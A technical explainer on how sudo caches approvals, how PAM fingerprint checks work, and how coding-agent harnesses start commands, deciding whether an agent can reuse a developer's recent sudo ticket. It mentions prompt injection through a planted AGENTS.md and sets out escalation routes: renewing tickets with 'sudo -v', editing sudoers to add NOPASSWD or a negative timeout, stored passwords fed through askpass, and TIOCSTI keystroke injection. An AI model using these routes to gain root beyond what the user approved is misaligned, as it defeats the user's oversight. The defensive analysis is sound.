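# Biometric Sudo and Cached Root Access in Terminals Shared with Coding Agents

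## What sudo checks, and what changes when an agent uses the same account

Sudo is a command on Linux, macOS and other Unix systems that runs another command as root, the account that ordinary file permissions do not restrict. It normally requires a password or, on many laptops, a fingerprint first. It then skips this check for a few minutes so that users don't have to authenticate again at every step of an administrative job.

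Suppose a developer, Dana, types a sudo command to install a package and touches the fingerprint reader. Dana is also running a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit files and run commands, in the same terminal. Two minutes later, the agent runs its own sudo command, which executes as root without a prompt.

Whether this happens on a given machine depends on sudo's settings, the operating system, and above all how the agent starts its commands. Depending on the setup, sudo may run the agent's command without a new check, require one, or be unable to run at all.

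### Root and the sudoers file

An ordinary account can change little beyond its own files. Installing a package for the whole machine requires root because it writes to system directories. Sudo can provide root because its program file has a permission setting called the "set-user-ID bit", which makes the system start sudo with root's powers no matter who launches it. Sudo therefore has those powers from its first instruction, and its checks determine whether the user's command gets them too.

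Sudo's decision depends on who called it. Linux keeps several user IDs for every process (a running program). The effective user ID determines what the process may do, and the real user ID identifies its owner. Sudo identifies its caller by the real user ID, according to *sudo(8)*, the manual page for sudo 1.9.18 (Miller, 2025). *credentials(7)*, the Linux manual page on process identifiers, states that each new process inherits its parent's user IDs. Dana's shell, any program Dana starts from it, and anything that program starts will therefore normally call sudo as Dana.

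Sudo then looks for a matching rule in the sudoers file, `/etc/sudoers`. *sudoers(5)*, the manual page for that file, gives the shape of a rule as "who where = (as_whom) what". A developer on a personal machine often has a rule as broad as this one, directly or through an administrators' group:

    dana  ALL = (ALL) ALL

It lets Dana run any command as any user, root included. Rules can be much narrower, and they can also drop the identity check. The tag for that is NOPASSWD, which lets the commands after it run without authentication until a PASSWD tag reverses it. One of the manual's own examples reads:

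    ray  rushmore = NOPASSWD: /bin/kill, PASSWD: /bin/ls, /usr/bin/lprm

On the machine rushmore, ray can run `kill` as root without authenticating, but has to authenticate for the other two commands.

*sudo(8)* has long warned against such rules for any file that the user can write to, because a user who can replace the command can run anything. The warning matters more with agents, since editing files is most of what they do. If Dana has a NOPASSWD rule for a deployment script in the home directory, sudo will run whatever the agent last wrote into that script without asking for a password.

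### How PAM decides

Where no rule lifts the check, sudo authenticates the user who called it, so Dana gives Dana's own password and not root's. On most systems sudo leaves the checking to PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), a framework that calls separate modules for passwords, fingerprints and other means of identification. On Linux the list for sudo is usually in `/etc/pam.d/sudo` and the files it includes. Boiled down, a list that accepts a fingerprint looks like this:

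    auth  sufficient  pam_fprintd.so
    auth  required    pam_unix.so

The top line calls the fingerprint module and the bottom line calls the password module. PAM tries them in that order, and the middle word on each line determines what happens when the module succeeds or fails. *pam.conf(5)*, from the Linux-PAM manual of December 2023, gives the rules. If a "sufficient" module succeeds, and no "required" module before it has failed, PAM reports success at once and skips the rest of the list. If it fails, PAM ignores the failure and moves on. If a "required" module fails, the whole check fails, but PAM still runs the remaining modules first.

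So a matching fingerprint gets Dana through without a password, and one that doesn't match leads to the password prompt. If the two lines were swapped, the fingerprint wouldn't affect the result, because a wrong password would fail the check even with a matching fingerprint, and a correct password would pass it without one. If both lines were "required", Dana would need both the fingerprint and the password.

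In the usual order, the fingerprint is an alternative to the password, not an additional requirement, so any person or program that has the password can skip the fingerprint. Sudo's `-S` option reads the password from standard input, the channel through which one program sends text to another. If a developer has left the password in a script or notes file that an agent can read, the fingerprint reader provides little protection.

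### Terminals and sessions

A terminal (tty) is the device through which a shell and its user exchange text. It was once a screen and keyboard on a cable, but today it is nearly always a pseudo-terminal (pty), which *pty(7)* describes as a pair of virtual devices. The shell uses one end, which behaves exactly like the old hardware. The other end is held by another program, such as a terminal window, the remote login tool ssh, or tmux, which keeps several shells running side by side. Whatever that program writes reaches the shell as though somebody had typed it, so the presence of a terminal is not evidence that a person is using it.

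Each process also belongs to a session, a group of processes that share at most one controlling terminal. A terminal can be the controlling terminal of only one session at a time. Opening a terminal window normally creates a new pseudo-terminal and a new session, with the shell as its leader. Child processes inherit the session, so an agent that Dana starts from the shell initially runs in Dana's session, attached to Dana's terminal.

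The agent's commands may not stay in the terminal session where the agent started. A program can start a child process in a new session with the `setsid` system call, and that session has no controlling terminal until its leader opens one. Programs that run commands for a user do this for practical reasons, such as being able to stop a runaway command along with everything it started.

By default, sudo keeps a separate record of past approval, called a ticket, for each terminal. It also reads passwords from the terminal, and if there is no terminal, it normally stops with the error "a terminal is required to read the password".

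An askpass helper can avoid that error. It is a program that collects the password, often through a small window, and passes it to sudo. Sudo calls the helper when the `-A` option requests it, or when there is no terminal and the user or administrator has configured a helper. Any process can configure one for the commands it starts by setting the `SUDO_ASKPASS` environment variable. The helper can therefore be a real password window or a two-line script that prints a stored password with nobody at the keyboard.

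### The agent and its harness

A language model only produces text. In a coding agent, the harness, which Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines as the software scaffold around the model, turns that text into action. The harness sends the model a task along with some of the project's files. The model replies with a request, such as to run the test suite. The harness runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times per task.

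An agent's commands normally run under the developer's own account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* (November 2026 version) lists any command the user could run among the things the company's coding agent can access. Agents inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, likewise act with whatever access their session has, according to the editor's December 2026 security guide.

Some agents, however, run commands in a sandbox, where they can do much less than the user's account can. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex, the company's coding agent, runs local commands by default in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, typically limited to the current project. Claude Code also offers an optional sandbox. Anthropic warns that without it, a shell command the user has approved can write anywhere the user's account can.

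When Dana types `sudo apt install jq`, the shell starts sudo. When the model requests the same command, the harness starts a shell, and that shell starts sudo. Because processes inherit user IDs, the real user ID is Dana's in both cases, and the same sudoers rule applies. Sudo's ordinary check identifies the user and the terminal, but not the program that composed the command or anyone's reason for wanting it.

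Sudo's log has the same gap. By default, sudo logs every attempt, successful or not, but it records an agent's command as Dana's. OpenAI (2026) encountered a more general version of this problem when its own staff used Codex. Conventional security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but investigators still have to work out why the agent did it and what the user wanted. The company responded by keeping the agent's own logs, including the user's prompts and the approval decisions, alongside the system logs.

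### Mistakes and planted instructions

An agent can issue a harmful root command without any attack, because the model can make a mistake. Faced with a "permission denied" error during a build, it might try `sudo chown -R dana /usr`, which makes Dana's account the owner of every file under `/usr`. On most Linux systems those files include sudo itself, which does not work unless root owns it, so the machine would be awkward to repair.

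The other way is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read, such as a web page, a bug report or a file in a downloaded project. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, which covers tests from May 2025, explains why this works. The editor kept the user's request and the retrieved text in separate, labelled messages, but the model received them as one continuous text, and leading models of the time sometimes followed instructions in the retrieved text.

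Such an attack has since happened outside the laboratory. *The Downloads Folder as an Agent Kill Chain* (Trent, 2026) recounts an October 2026 report by researchers at Forever Security, who said their monitoring had stopped an agent in mid-session on a customer's machine. The agent was following a planted AGENTS.md, a file that customarily holds standing instructions for coding agents, in the Downloads folder. The attack did not depend on an unknown flaw in the model. Planted text can request a sudo command as easily as any other command, and if sudo does not require authentication at that moment, the command runs as root.

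### Three questions a check can answer

A check before a root command can establish that the request comes from the right user, that a person is at the machine now, or that this person approved this particular command. When people typed all their own commands, they rarely needed to separate the three, because whoever entered the password had just typed the command, so one prompt seemed to cover everything. When an agent uses the same account, some of these can be true while others are false.

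**Is this the right user?** Sudo checks this well. The system maintains the real user ID, and a password or fingerprint confirms it. But the agent runs as the same user, so this check does not restrict it.

A touch on a fingerprint reader is decent evidence that a person is present when sudo runs a command, provided the touch was for that command. A password is weaker evidence because a program can supply it through `-S` or an askpass script, and a NOPASSWD rule provides no evidence.

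**Did that person approve this command?** Sudo offers very little evidence of this, even when it prompts. An administrator can customise the password prompt, but the command is not among the details that *sudo(8)* lists as filled in automatically: the host name, the calling user, the user the command will run as, and the user whose password sudo requires. If a prompt appears while Dana and the agent are both working, Dana may well authenticate for the wrong command. In Copilot sessions, VS Code has an experimental masked field that keeps such passwords away from the model, and its guide still tells users to review the command that is requesting one.

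The harness is better placed because it has the full text of the command before anything runs. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user sees most commands and approves or declines them. But from version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start by default in Auto mode, in which a second model reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky. OpenAI described a similar reviewer for Codex in May 2026. These reviewers may well catch a bad `chown`, but they can misjudge a command, and a sudo command they allow may run without anyone having read it.

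Even an informed approval can cover more than it seems to. If Dana approves `sudo sh`, which opens a shell as root, sudo applies its rules to that command but not to anything typed in the shell afterwards. *sudo(8)* says there is no easy way to keep users from getting a root shell if they may run arbitrary commands through sudo, as Dana's rule allows.

In the scene with the package, Dana's touch showed that the right user was present, and Dana had typed the command personally. Two minutes later, sudo checked neither of these things. It found a valid ticket, which has fields for the user, the session, the terminal or parent process, and the time, but none for the program or the command (Miller, 2023, *sudoers_timestamp(5)*).

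## How sudo remembers an approval

Sudo keeps each user's tickets in one small file and checks it on nearly every call. When an agent runs sudo, it can reuse the approval Dana gave by touch only if sudo finds the same ticket it wrote for Dana.

### One call, step by step

Suppose Dana types `sudo apt install jq` as the first sudo command of the day. Sudo finds the sudoers rule that allows the command, then checks whether Dana must authenticate. This check is in Miller's *check.c*, part of sudo 1.9.17p2. The code first handles calls that need no authentication, such as commands under a NOPASSWD rule, calls by members of a group the administrator has exempted, and calls by root.

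Sudo never opens the ticket file for such calls, so an agent that runs a NOPASSWD command once a minute neither creates a ticket nor extends an existing one.

Dana's command needs authentication, so sudo opens Dana's ticket file. Kaitai's *Sudoers Time Stamp file*, a description of the format for programs that parse it, lists `/run/sudo/ts` and `/var/lib/sudo/ts` as typical directories. Since version 1.9.15, sudo has used the numeric user ID as the file's name. By default root owns the file, and sudo's *timestamp.c* sets permissions that deny access to every other ordinary account, so an agent running as Dana can't edit a ticket or copy one to another terminal. The agent can use a ticket only by calling sudo from a process that matches the ticket. If the file is older than the last boot, sudo deletes it, so tickets don't survive a restart.

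Sudo then searches the file for a record that matches its caller. On this first call there isn't one, so sudo adds a record, marks it as disabled and locks it. It then calls PAM, which runs the fingerprint module, and Dana touches the reader. After PAM returns success, sudo runs one more approval step, which can still refuse an authenticated user. If that step passes, sudo enables the record, writes the current time in it and runs `apt`.

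Two minutes later, the agent runs its own sudo command in the same terminal session. Sudo finds an enabled record less than five minutes old, so it skips authentication but still performs the approval step. It updates the record with the new time before the command runs. Sudo initialises PAM on every call because PAM also sets up the command's session, but when the record is valid, sudo does not reach the fingerprint module.

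PAM reports success or failure to sudo, which then writes the ticket. The ticket has no field for the method of authentication, so a fingerprint leaves the same ticket as a password. Making both "required" in the PAM list would make the ticket harder to obtain, but an agent could use it just as freely afterwards.

Sudo holds the lock until authentication is complete, so that a command line with two sudo calls produces only one prompt. But if Dana's password prompt is open when an agent calls sudo from the same terminal session, the agent's call also waits for the lock, finds the ticket Dana has just created, and proceeds without a prompt.

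### The fields of a ticket, and the reuse they prevent

Dana's record might look like this, with the fields that *sudoers_timestamp(5)* lists put into plain words:

    type          terminal record
    user ID       1000 (dana)
    session ID    4312
    start time    when process 4312 started
    time stamp    when sudo last wrote or renewed the ticket
    terminal      device number of /dev/pts/3

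Sudo records much of this because earlier versions recorded less, and their tickets could apply where they shouldn't. Originally, each user's ticket was an empty file, and sudo used the file's modification time as the time of approval. An approval in one terminal covered every terminal the user had open. Version 1.4.0 added support for separate tickets for each terminal by appending the terminal's name to the file name.

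When Dana closes a window, however, its terminal name, `/dev/pts/3`, becomes free, and the next window may get it. If sudo checked only the name, it would accept the closed window's ticket in the new one. To prevent this, version 1.7.3 stored more details of the terminal device, and 1.8.6p7 added the session ID. The new window has a different session ID from the one in the old ticket, so sudo doesn't accept that ticket.

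Session IDs recur as well, because a session takes its ID from the process that leads it and the system eventually reuses process numbers. Since version 1.8.22, sudo has therefore also recorded when the session leader started, which distinguishes a new leader from an earlier one with the same number. The manual says this prevents reuse of an approval after logout only "in most cases", because some systems offer no easy way to find out when a process started.

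Version 1.8.10 had meanwhile replaced the scattered files with the current single file per user. That file holds many records in a format that later versions could extend, so they could add the start time without changing the layout again.

If the system has a monotonic clock, one that never moves backwards, sudo uses it for the time stamp. This prevents a user from reviving an expired ticket by setting the system's date back. On systems without such a clock, the code looks for time stamps implausibly far in the future, which suggest that "someone has been fooling with the clock". Where possible, sudo also uses a clock that keeps counting while the machine sleeps. If Dana closes the laptop for ten minutes, the five-minute ticket will have expired by the time the laptop wakes.

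The user ID identifies the account whose password or fingerprint sudo checked. This is normally Dana's own account, but an administrator can set the `targetpw` option to make sudo require the target account's password, or `rootpw` to require root's. Sudo then uses the user ID to avoid accepting an approval obtained with one account's password when another account's password is required.

By default, sudo does not keep separate tickets for different target accounts. If Dana runs `sudo -u postgres psql` to open a database as the database's own account, the resulting ticket is also valid for running a command as root.

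These changes guard against reuse from somewhere else or after the session has ended, but they don't distinguish between two programs that share a session. If Dana starts an agent from the shell and the agent's commands stay in that session, every field matches.

### How sudo finds the terminal

A controlling terminal belongs to the session, so a command in that session keeps it even when its input or output is connected to another program instead of the screen. On Linux, the kernel lists each process's controlling terminal under `/proc`, and sudo reads it from there.

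Take this command:

    grep error app.log | sudo tee /root/errors.txt > /dev/null

Sudo's input here is a pipe, a channel from one program to the next, and its output goes to `/dev/null`, which discards it. Neither is a terminal, but if Dana runs the line in the window where `apt` ran a minute earlier, sudo still finds the same ticket and doesn't prompt. The lock described above depends on this behaviour, because two sudo calls joined by a pipe could not share a terminal's ticket if the pipe detached them from the terminal.

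A harness usually captures a command's output through pipes, but that alone does not prevent the command from using Dana's ticket. If the harness starts the command in a new session or gives it a new pseudo-terminal as its controlling terminal, the command can't use her ticket because sudo looks for a different record.

### Ticket types

The record above is of the default type, `tty`, which keeps a separate record for each terminal. Administrators can choose another type with the sudoers option `timestamp_type`, which determines which later sudo commands an approval covers.

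With `ppid`, short for parent process ID, a ticket covers sudo commands that the same process started. Delinea's *dzdo timestamp type*, from the manual of a commercial tool similar to sudo, says the parent is usually the shell and that commands from a shell script authenticate separately. In the opening scene, the agent's command would need its own check even in the same terminal, because its parent is the harness or a shell that the harness started, while the parent of Dana's command is Dana's shell. The agent could still use Dana's ticket if it typed into Dana's shell, which tools that control a terminal can do.

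With `global`, one ticket covers all of a user's sessions. Sudo ignores the terminal, the session and the parent process, so Dana's touch in one window authorises an agent in any other window, or an agent with no terminal. Of the four types, only `global` works the same however a harness starts its commands.

The `kernel` type exists only on OpenBSD, a security-focused Unix system. There, sudo opens the terminal and checks whether the kernel has a current approval, so there is no record on disk. OpenBSD limits these approvals to an hour.

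If a process has no terminal, for instance because it runs in the background or in a new session, sudo falls back to a parent-process ticket under `tty`. Apple's published source code for sudo has the same rule, and Miller (2018), in *sudo changeset 11171:26c527166a0c*, extended it to the `kernel` type for consistency. So if a background program calls sudo with an askpass helper and Dana enters the password, another sudo command from the same parent may run without a prompt.

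The manual and the code disagree about when sudo compares session IDs. According to *sudoers_timestamp(5)*, sudo uses the session ID only for terminal tickets, but the code in 1.9.17p2 compares it for every type except `global`. Suppose a background program starts two sudo commands a minute apart, each in a new session. If sudo followed the manual, the ticket from the first command would serve for both. In practice, sudo authenticates again because the session IDs differ. A harness that creates a new session for each command would therefore get a new check each time, even if all its commands had the same parent.

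### Why a five-minute ticket can last all day

The timeout runs from the ticket's last use, not from the moment Dana authenticated. *sudoers_timestamp(5)* gives a default of five minutes and states that sudo updates the time stamp with each command. The rest is arithmetic. If a sudo command runs every four minutes, the ticket is never more than four minutes old:

| Time | Sudo command | Age of ticket | Result |
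|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Dana installs a package | none | Dana touches the reader; sudo writes the ticket |
| 09:04 | agent's first command | 4 minutes | no check; ticket renewed |
| 09:08 | agent's second command | 4 minutes | no check; ticket renewed |
| every 4 minutes | agent's further commands | 4 minutes | no check; ticket renewed |
| 17:00 | agent's 120th command | 4 minutes | no check; ticket renewed |
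| 17:05 | any command | 5 minutes | new check |

Over an eight-hour day, one touch has authorized 120 commands that Dana didn't type. If the window closed five minutes after each authentication regardless of later commands, it would have expired before every second command, and sudo would have required 61 checks that day. With a 15-minute timeout, the default on some Linux systems, one command every 14 minutes is enough to keep the approval from expiring.

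An agent can extend the ticket unintentionally during a long job that uses sudo often, such as setting up a server. A program could also extend it deliberately with `sudo -v`, which renews the ticket without running a command as root.

Sudo accepts a ticket only if its age is less than the timeout, so with a five-minute timeout, a sudo command run exactly five minutes after the last one requires authentication again. Sudo records the time before it runs a command, so the timeout counts down while the command runs. If Dana starts a seven-minute system upgrade at 10:00, the ticket expires at 10:05 unless another sudo command renews it, and the next sudo command after the upgrade needs a new check. The timeout doesn't affect commands that have already started, so the upgrade continues, and a root shell opened at 09:02 still has root access in the afternoon.

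### Changing the timeout

The sudoers option `timestamp_timeout` sets the number of minutes. An administrator can set it for everyone or for one user:

    Defaults:dana  timestamp_timeout=2

With a positive value, tickets work as described so far. With zero, sudo doesn't use the ticket file and asks for authentication again for every command that requires it. Only zero completely prevents commands in the same session from reusing an earlier approval.

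If the timeout is negative, sudo ignores a ticket's age, but it still compares the terminal and session and deletes ticket files from before the last boot. Dana therefore has to authenticate once per terminal session until the machine restarts, and an agent in that session can use the ticket for as long as the session lasts. A comment in the code is slightly too strong in saying that such tickets expire only by hand, through `sudo -k`. With OpenBSD's `kernel` type, sudo stores no approval on the terminal if the timeout is negative.

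Sudo's record of an approval, called a ticket, stores the time of last use but no expiry date. Sudo applies whatever timeout is in force when the next command arrives, so lowering the timeout affects existing tickets immediately, and raising it can make an expired ticket valid again. For example, a ticket last used eight minutes ago has expired under a five-minute timeout but becomes valid again if the administrator raises the timeout to 15 minutes.

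Only root can change the sudoers file, which protects the setting from an agent without a ticket. But once an agent has a ticket, it can use a single root command to add a negative timeout or a NOPASSWD rule to the file, making further approvals unnecessary.

### Options for a single call

Users can also control tickets from the command line. The table assumes the default settings and a command that requires authentication.

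| Call | If the ticket is valid | If there is no valid ticket | Effect on tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sudo command` | runs the command | authenticates first | writes or renews |
| `sudo -n command` | runs the command | stops with an error | renews a valid ticket |
| `sudo -N command` | runs the command | authenticates first | none |
| `sudo -k command` | authenticates anyway | authenticates first | none |
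| `sudo -v` | runs nothing | authenticates | writes or renews |
| `sudo -k` | runs nothing | runs nothing | disables the ticket for this terminal session |
| `sudo -K` | runs nothing | runs nothing | deletes all of the user's tickets |

The `-n` option is for scripts, which can't answer a prompt. Any program can also use it to test for a ticket. If `sudo -n true` succeeds, either a ticket is valid or the rules don't require authentication for that command. If authentication is required and no ticket is valid, `sudo -n` fails immediately, unless an administrator has set `noninteractive_auth`, which makes sudo attempt authentication anyway.

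Checking for a sudo ticket used to renew it. The sudo project's post *Running sudo without updating cached credentials* gives the example of `sudo -nv`, which some people put in their command prompt to show whether they still have a ticket. Each time the prompt appeared, the command restarted the five-minute timeout. Version 1.9.12 added the `-N` option, so `sudo -Nnv` checks for a ticket without renewing it.

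The option is also useful for ordinary commands. If Dana has no valid ticket and runs `sudo -N apt install jq`, sudo authenticates Dana but doesn't save a ticket that an agent could use. If Dana already has a valid ticket, sudo uses it without extending its lifetime.

The two uses of `-k` are easy to mix up. Followed by a command, it makes sudo ignore the ticket for that one call, so Dana gets a new check, but an earlier ticket stays valid and the agent can still use it. To remove the ticket, Dana has to run `sudo -k` without a command. With one ticket per terminal, this has to be done in the window where the agent is running. `sudo -K` works from any window because it deletes the whole ticket file.

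### Defaults on current systems

The sudo project's own default is to remember an approval for five minutes, as of the manual for version 1.9.17p2. The *sudoers_timestamp(5)* manual that comes with macOS, for version 1.9.13p2, also lists a five-minute default and a separate ticket for each terminal.

Debian and Ubuntu have used a longer period of 15 minutes, according to the sudo manuals for Debian 11 and Ubuntu 24.04 (sudo 1.9.15p5). The online copy of *sudoers_timestamp(5)* for Debian 13 (sudo 1.9.16p2) has a blank where the number should be. On any machine with the original sudo, running `sudo -V` as root prints the timeout among the other settings, which is safer than relying on another system's manual page.

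After Dana's last sudo command, an agent on a Mac has just under five minutes to use the ticket. On Ubuntu 24.04 it has just under fifteen, which leaves more time for another sudo command to restart the period.

### How sudo-rs differs

Sudo-rs has been Ubuntu's default sudo since version 25.10, released in October 2025, according to Ubuntu's *System utility replacements*. It is a rewrite of sudo in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *sudo-rs* dates its first release to August 2023 and thanks Miller for advice on the implementation. Earlier Ubuntu releases keep the original sudo, which also remains available on the newer ones.

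The sudo-rs rewrite changes little for Dana in the opening scene. In version 0.2.3, sudo-rs writes a terminal ticket containing the device, the session ID, the session leader's start time and the authenticated user ID. It gets the terminal from the process, so it can still identify the terminal when a command uses pipes, and it renews a valid ticket on each use. Version 0.2.13 still uses the same kinds of record. The default timeout has been 15 minutes, as in Ubuntu's older sudo, but readers can check `man sudoers-rs` for their installed version.

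Without a terminal, sudo-rs 0.2.3 can behave differently from the original sudo. It also falls back to the parent process, but it matches only the parent's ID, the parent's start time and the authenticated user, and ignores the session ID. In the earlier example of a background program that starts two sudo commands in separate sessions, the original would authenticate twice, while sudo-rs would reuse the first command's ticket for the second. A harness that starts sudo directly and relies on new sessions to separate its commands therefore gets less separation from sudo-rs once one of its calls has authenticated. If each command gets its own intermediate shell, the parents differ and neither program reuses the ticket.

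If sudo-rs can't determine when the relevant process started, it uses no ticket, whereas the original sudo continues with the fields it has. Sudo-rs also has no equivalent of the `global` type, so one approval can't be extended to every terminal. It stores its tickets in a separate directory, `/var/run/sudo-rs/ts`. On a machine with both programs, neither can use the other's tickets, and deleting one program's tickets leaves the other's in place.

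A flaw in sudo-rs showed why the record includes the user ID. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025) describes how sudo-rs, from version 0.2.5 until 0.2.10, stored the wrong user ID when `targetpw` or `rootpw` was on. Suppose Dana knows the password for the `deploy` account but not root's. With `targetpw` on, Dana could authenticate as `deploy` and get a ticket that named Dana's own account. Dana could then use that ticket to run a command as root from the same terminal without entering root's password, which `targetpw` should have required. The flaw didn't affect the usual setup, in which users enter their own password.

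The sudo-rs project warns that it may never add some features of the original sudo. Ubuntu lists among the missing features the ability to record a command's input and output, which would help an administrator reconstruct what an agent typed into a root shell. The prompt used to name the user, but now begins with `[sudo: authenticate]` and repeats whatever PAM requests, such as a password or a PIN. Ubuntu reports that this change most often causes trouble for automated scripts, which wait for the old wording until they time out.

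## How coding agents start commands, and which of them find the ticket

An agent's harness can start a sudo command in the user's terminal session, in a new session with no terminal, or in a new pseudo-terminal. It can also type the command into a terminal it shares with the user. Under sudo's default settings, the command can use the ticket, sudo's record of the user's recent approval, only if it runs in the terminal session where the user gave that approval.

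### Four ways to start a command

The simplest harness starts a command as an ordinary child process, which stays in Dana's terminal session. The agent's sudo command therefore finds the ticket from that session and runs without a check, as in the opening scene.

Some harnesses also put each command in a new process group, a set of processes that they can stop together. Dana's ticket still works, because a session can contain many process groups and the ticket doesn't record them. Without a valid ticket, sudo may hang at the password prompt, even if the same command would have run a minute after Dana's last approval. This happens because a terminal accepts input for only one group at a time, and the system stops a background process that tries to read from it.

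A harness can instead detach the command from the terminal with `setsid`, the system call described in GNU's *Process Group Functions*. Sudo then falls back to a parent-process ticket. Dana's terminal ticket doesn't count, because Miller's source code for sudo requires the types of the two records to match. Sudo has to authenticate Dana again, and if that requires a password, it has no terminal to read one from. A user of version 1.7.39 of the code editor Cursor reported the resulting error in *Regression* in October 2025.

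When the harness starts each command in a new pseudo-terminal and session, sudo can prompt there. It looks for a terminal ticket but doesn't find Dana's, because the device and session are new. The harness then has to show Dana the prompt and pass the keystrokes back. A new pseudo-terminal doesn't separate the command if the harness leaves the command in Dana's session. Even with its input and output connected to the pseudo-terminal, the command's controlling terminal is still Dana's, so sudo finds Dana's ticket.

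In the last case, Dana and the agent both type into a terminal that stays open, such as a tmux window. The shell, session and terminal are the same whoever types the command, so an approval for a sudo command from either one also covers later commands from the other, even with the `ppid` ticket type.

### Approvals given inside the agent's own shell

Dana may also authenticate for a command that the agent started. The new ticket then applies where that command is running, which may not be Dana's window.

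Suppose the harness gives each command its own pseudo-terminal. The agent runs `sudo apt update`, and Dana enters the password. When the agent then runs `sudo apt install jq`, sudo prompts again because the terminal is new. If the agent had joined both commands on one line with `&&`, the second call would have used the first call's ticket. In a script with twenty sudo calls, the later calls would also use the first call's ticket, including any that Dana hasn't read.

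If the harness keeps one shell open for several commands, the approval carries over between them, and each sudo command renews it. An agent that can't use any of Dana's earlier approvals may therefore still be able to run sudo commands all day after Dana approves one in the agent's shell.

The table assumes the default ticket type, a ticket that hasn't expired, and a sudoers rule that requires authentication.

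| Where the harness runs the command | Ticket that sudo looks for | Dana's recent approval in the window | Approval given during an agent's command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's terminal session | Dana's terminal | carries over | covers later commands by the agent and by Dana |
| a new session with no terminal | the parent process | doesn't carry over | covers later sudo calls from the same parent in that session |
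| a new pseudo-terminal | the new terminal | doesn't carry over | covers later sudo calls in that terminal session |
| a terminal Dana also types into | the shared terminal | carries over | covers later commands by the agent and by Dana |

A separate shell for each command may help less than it seems to with sudo-rs, which ignores the session when there is no terminal. A shell given a single command often replaces itself with that command, so the harness is sudo's direct parent every time.

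To cancel an approval in the agent's pseudo-terminal from another window, Dana needs `sudo -K`.

### How Codex left the user's terminal

Codex CLI, the terminal version of OpenAI's agent, used to leave commands in the user's session. AGCodex, a fork of Codex, preserves the code that Codex used in 2025 in its *spawn.rs* file. That code gives the command no input, captures its output through pipes, and has Linux stop the command if Codex exits, but it doesn't start a new session. A sudo command that ran outside Codex's sandbox could therefore use a ticket from the window where Dana had started Codex.

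By January 2026, Codex was putting commands in their own process groups. Traut's *Avoid setpgid for inherited stdio on macOS* describes a fix, largely written by Codex, for sandboxed commands such as `elixir -v` that hung on the Mac. Codex had moved the command to a new group "while still attached to the controlling TTY", and macOS stopped the command when it tried to read from the terminal. The fix applied only to commands that share Codex's input and output. Ordinary shell commands, whose output Codex captures, kept their separate groups but stayed in the user's session.

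On 19 January 2026, OpenAI made the change that matters for sudo: Codex now detaches commands that it runs without a pseudo-terminal. OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2026) lists this as "detach non-tty childs" (#9477). Five days earlier, OpenAI had added pipes as an alternative to pseudo-terminals in this part of the code. Two days after that, it closed the input of piped commands, because search tools such as `rg` could wait for input forever.

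LHA, an agent whose code for starting commands closely resembles Codex's, shows what the January change probably looks like. Version 1.0.2 calls a function named `detach_from_tty` before each ordinary shell command, but not before commands meant to share the agent's terminal. Since `setsid` is the standard way to leave a terminal, Codex's piped commands have very likely had no controlling terminal since the January change, so sudo can't match them to Dana's ticket.

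OpenAI's list doesn't mention sudo as a reason for the change, and more ordinary problems can justify it. In March, *Fix TTY detach handling and keep Auto Drive completion interactive* (cbusillo, 2026) proposed a similar change to another agent because that agent's interface could seem unresponsive after control of the terminal changed. The better separation of approvals looks like a side effect of terminal repairs, so a later repair could undo it with just as little notice.

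Codex can also run a command in a pseudo-terminal. OpenAI's *codex-utils-pty* (2026), the guide to the code that does this, describes both methods, and both were still there in March 2026. A command with its own pseudo-terminal doesn't match the ticket from Dana's window either. But it can display a password prompt, and its terminal can have its own ticket.

### Why sudo fails in Codex's Linux sandbox

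On Linux, Codex's default sandbox stops sudo before it checks for a ticket. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026), the April version normally builds the sandbox with bubblewrap, a tool that gives programs a restricted view of the system, and then sets the process flag `no_new_privs`.

The flag makes Linux ignore the set-user-ID bit, which normally gives sudo root privileges. Every child process inherits the flag, and no process can remove it. When the agent runs sudo in the sandbox, sudo therefore starts with Dana's ordinary privileges and stops with an error because it isn't running as root.

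At that point sudo hasn't opened the ticket file, so a valid ticket makes no difference, and neither does the right password, a fingerprint or a NOPASSWD rule.

The sandbox also has its own user namespace, a private set of user IDs. The machine's real root account normally has no matching ID there, so the set-user-ID bit on sudo would have no effect even without the `no_new_privs` flag. Codex can also fall back to an older sandbox based on Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting file access. Linux requires ordinary programs to set `no_new_privs` before they use Landlock, so sudo fails there too.

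### When the user lets a command out of the sandbox

OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes an `on-request` policy, under which Codex works inside the sandbox and asks the user before going beyond it. If Dana approves a sudo command, Codex starts it outside the sandbox, so sudo can become root again. The terminal determines whether sudo then requires its own authentication.

With the 2025 code, Dana's click could be the only check. If Dana had used sudo in that window a few minutes earlier, the approved command would have found the ticket and run as root immediately. Since the January change, sudo should run a new check after the click. A piped command that needs a password will usually fail because it has no terminal, while a command in a pseudo-terminal can prompt for the password.

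Dana can also skip the approval click. Full access combines the `danger-full-access` sandbox mode with the `never` approval policy, so Codex runs commands without a sandbox or approval prompts. Codex's rules can also let chosen commands run outside the sandbox. But if Codex is running in a container that sets `no_new_privs`, none of these settings makes sudo work, because Codex can't remove an inherited flag.

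On macOS, Codex uses the built-in Seatbelt sandbox, and `no_new_privs` doesn't exist. OpenAI's guide doesn't make clear whether sudo can start inside Seatbelt, but it says that commands inherit the sandbox limits of the process that started them. So even if sudo ran, an installation that writes to system directories would probably fail.

Terminal access is a separate concern on the Mac. *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, records a change from around December 2025 that lets sandboxed programs control terminals they already have open. The description of the change lists TIOCSTI as a risk. TIOCSTI is a system request that inserts characters into a terminal's input as if somebody had typed them. A sandboxed program with access to Dana's terminal could in principle use it to type a sudo command into Dana's shell, which is outside the sandbox and may have a valid ticket. The developer accepted the risk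 because Codex gives the program its own terminal, and the attack needs access to a more sensitive one.

### Agents that handle the password prompt

Google's Gemini CLI runs shell commands in new pseudo-terminals. *Say hello to a new level of interactivity in Gemini CLI* (Zahavi and Wotherspoon, 2025) announced this as the default from version 0.9.0, released in October 2025. The program continuously displays snapshots of the hidden terminal, and the user can press ctrl+f to type into that terminal.

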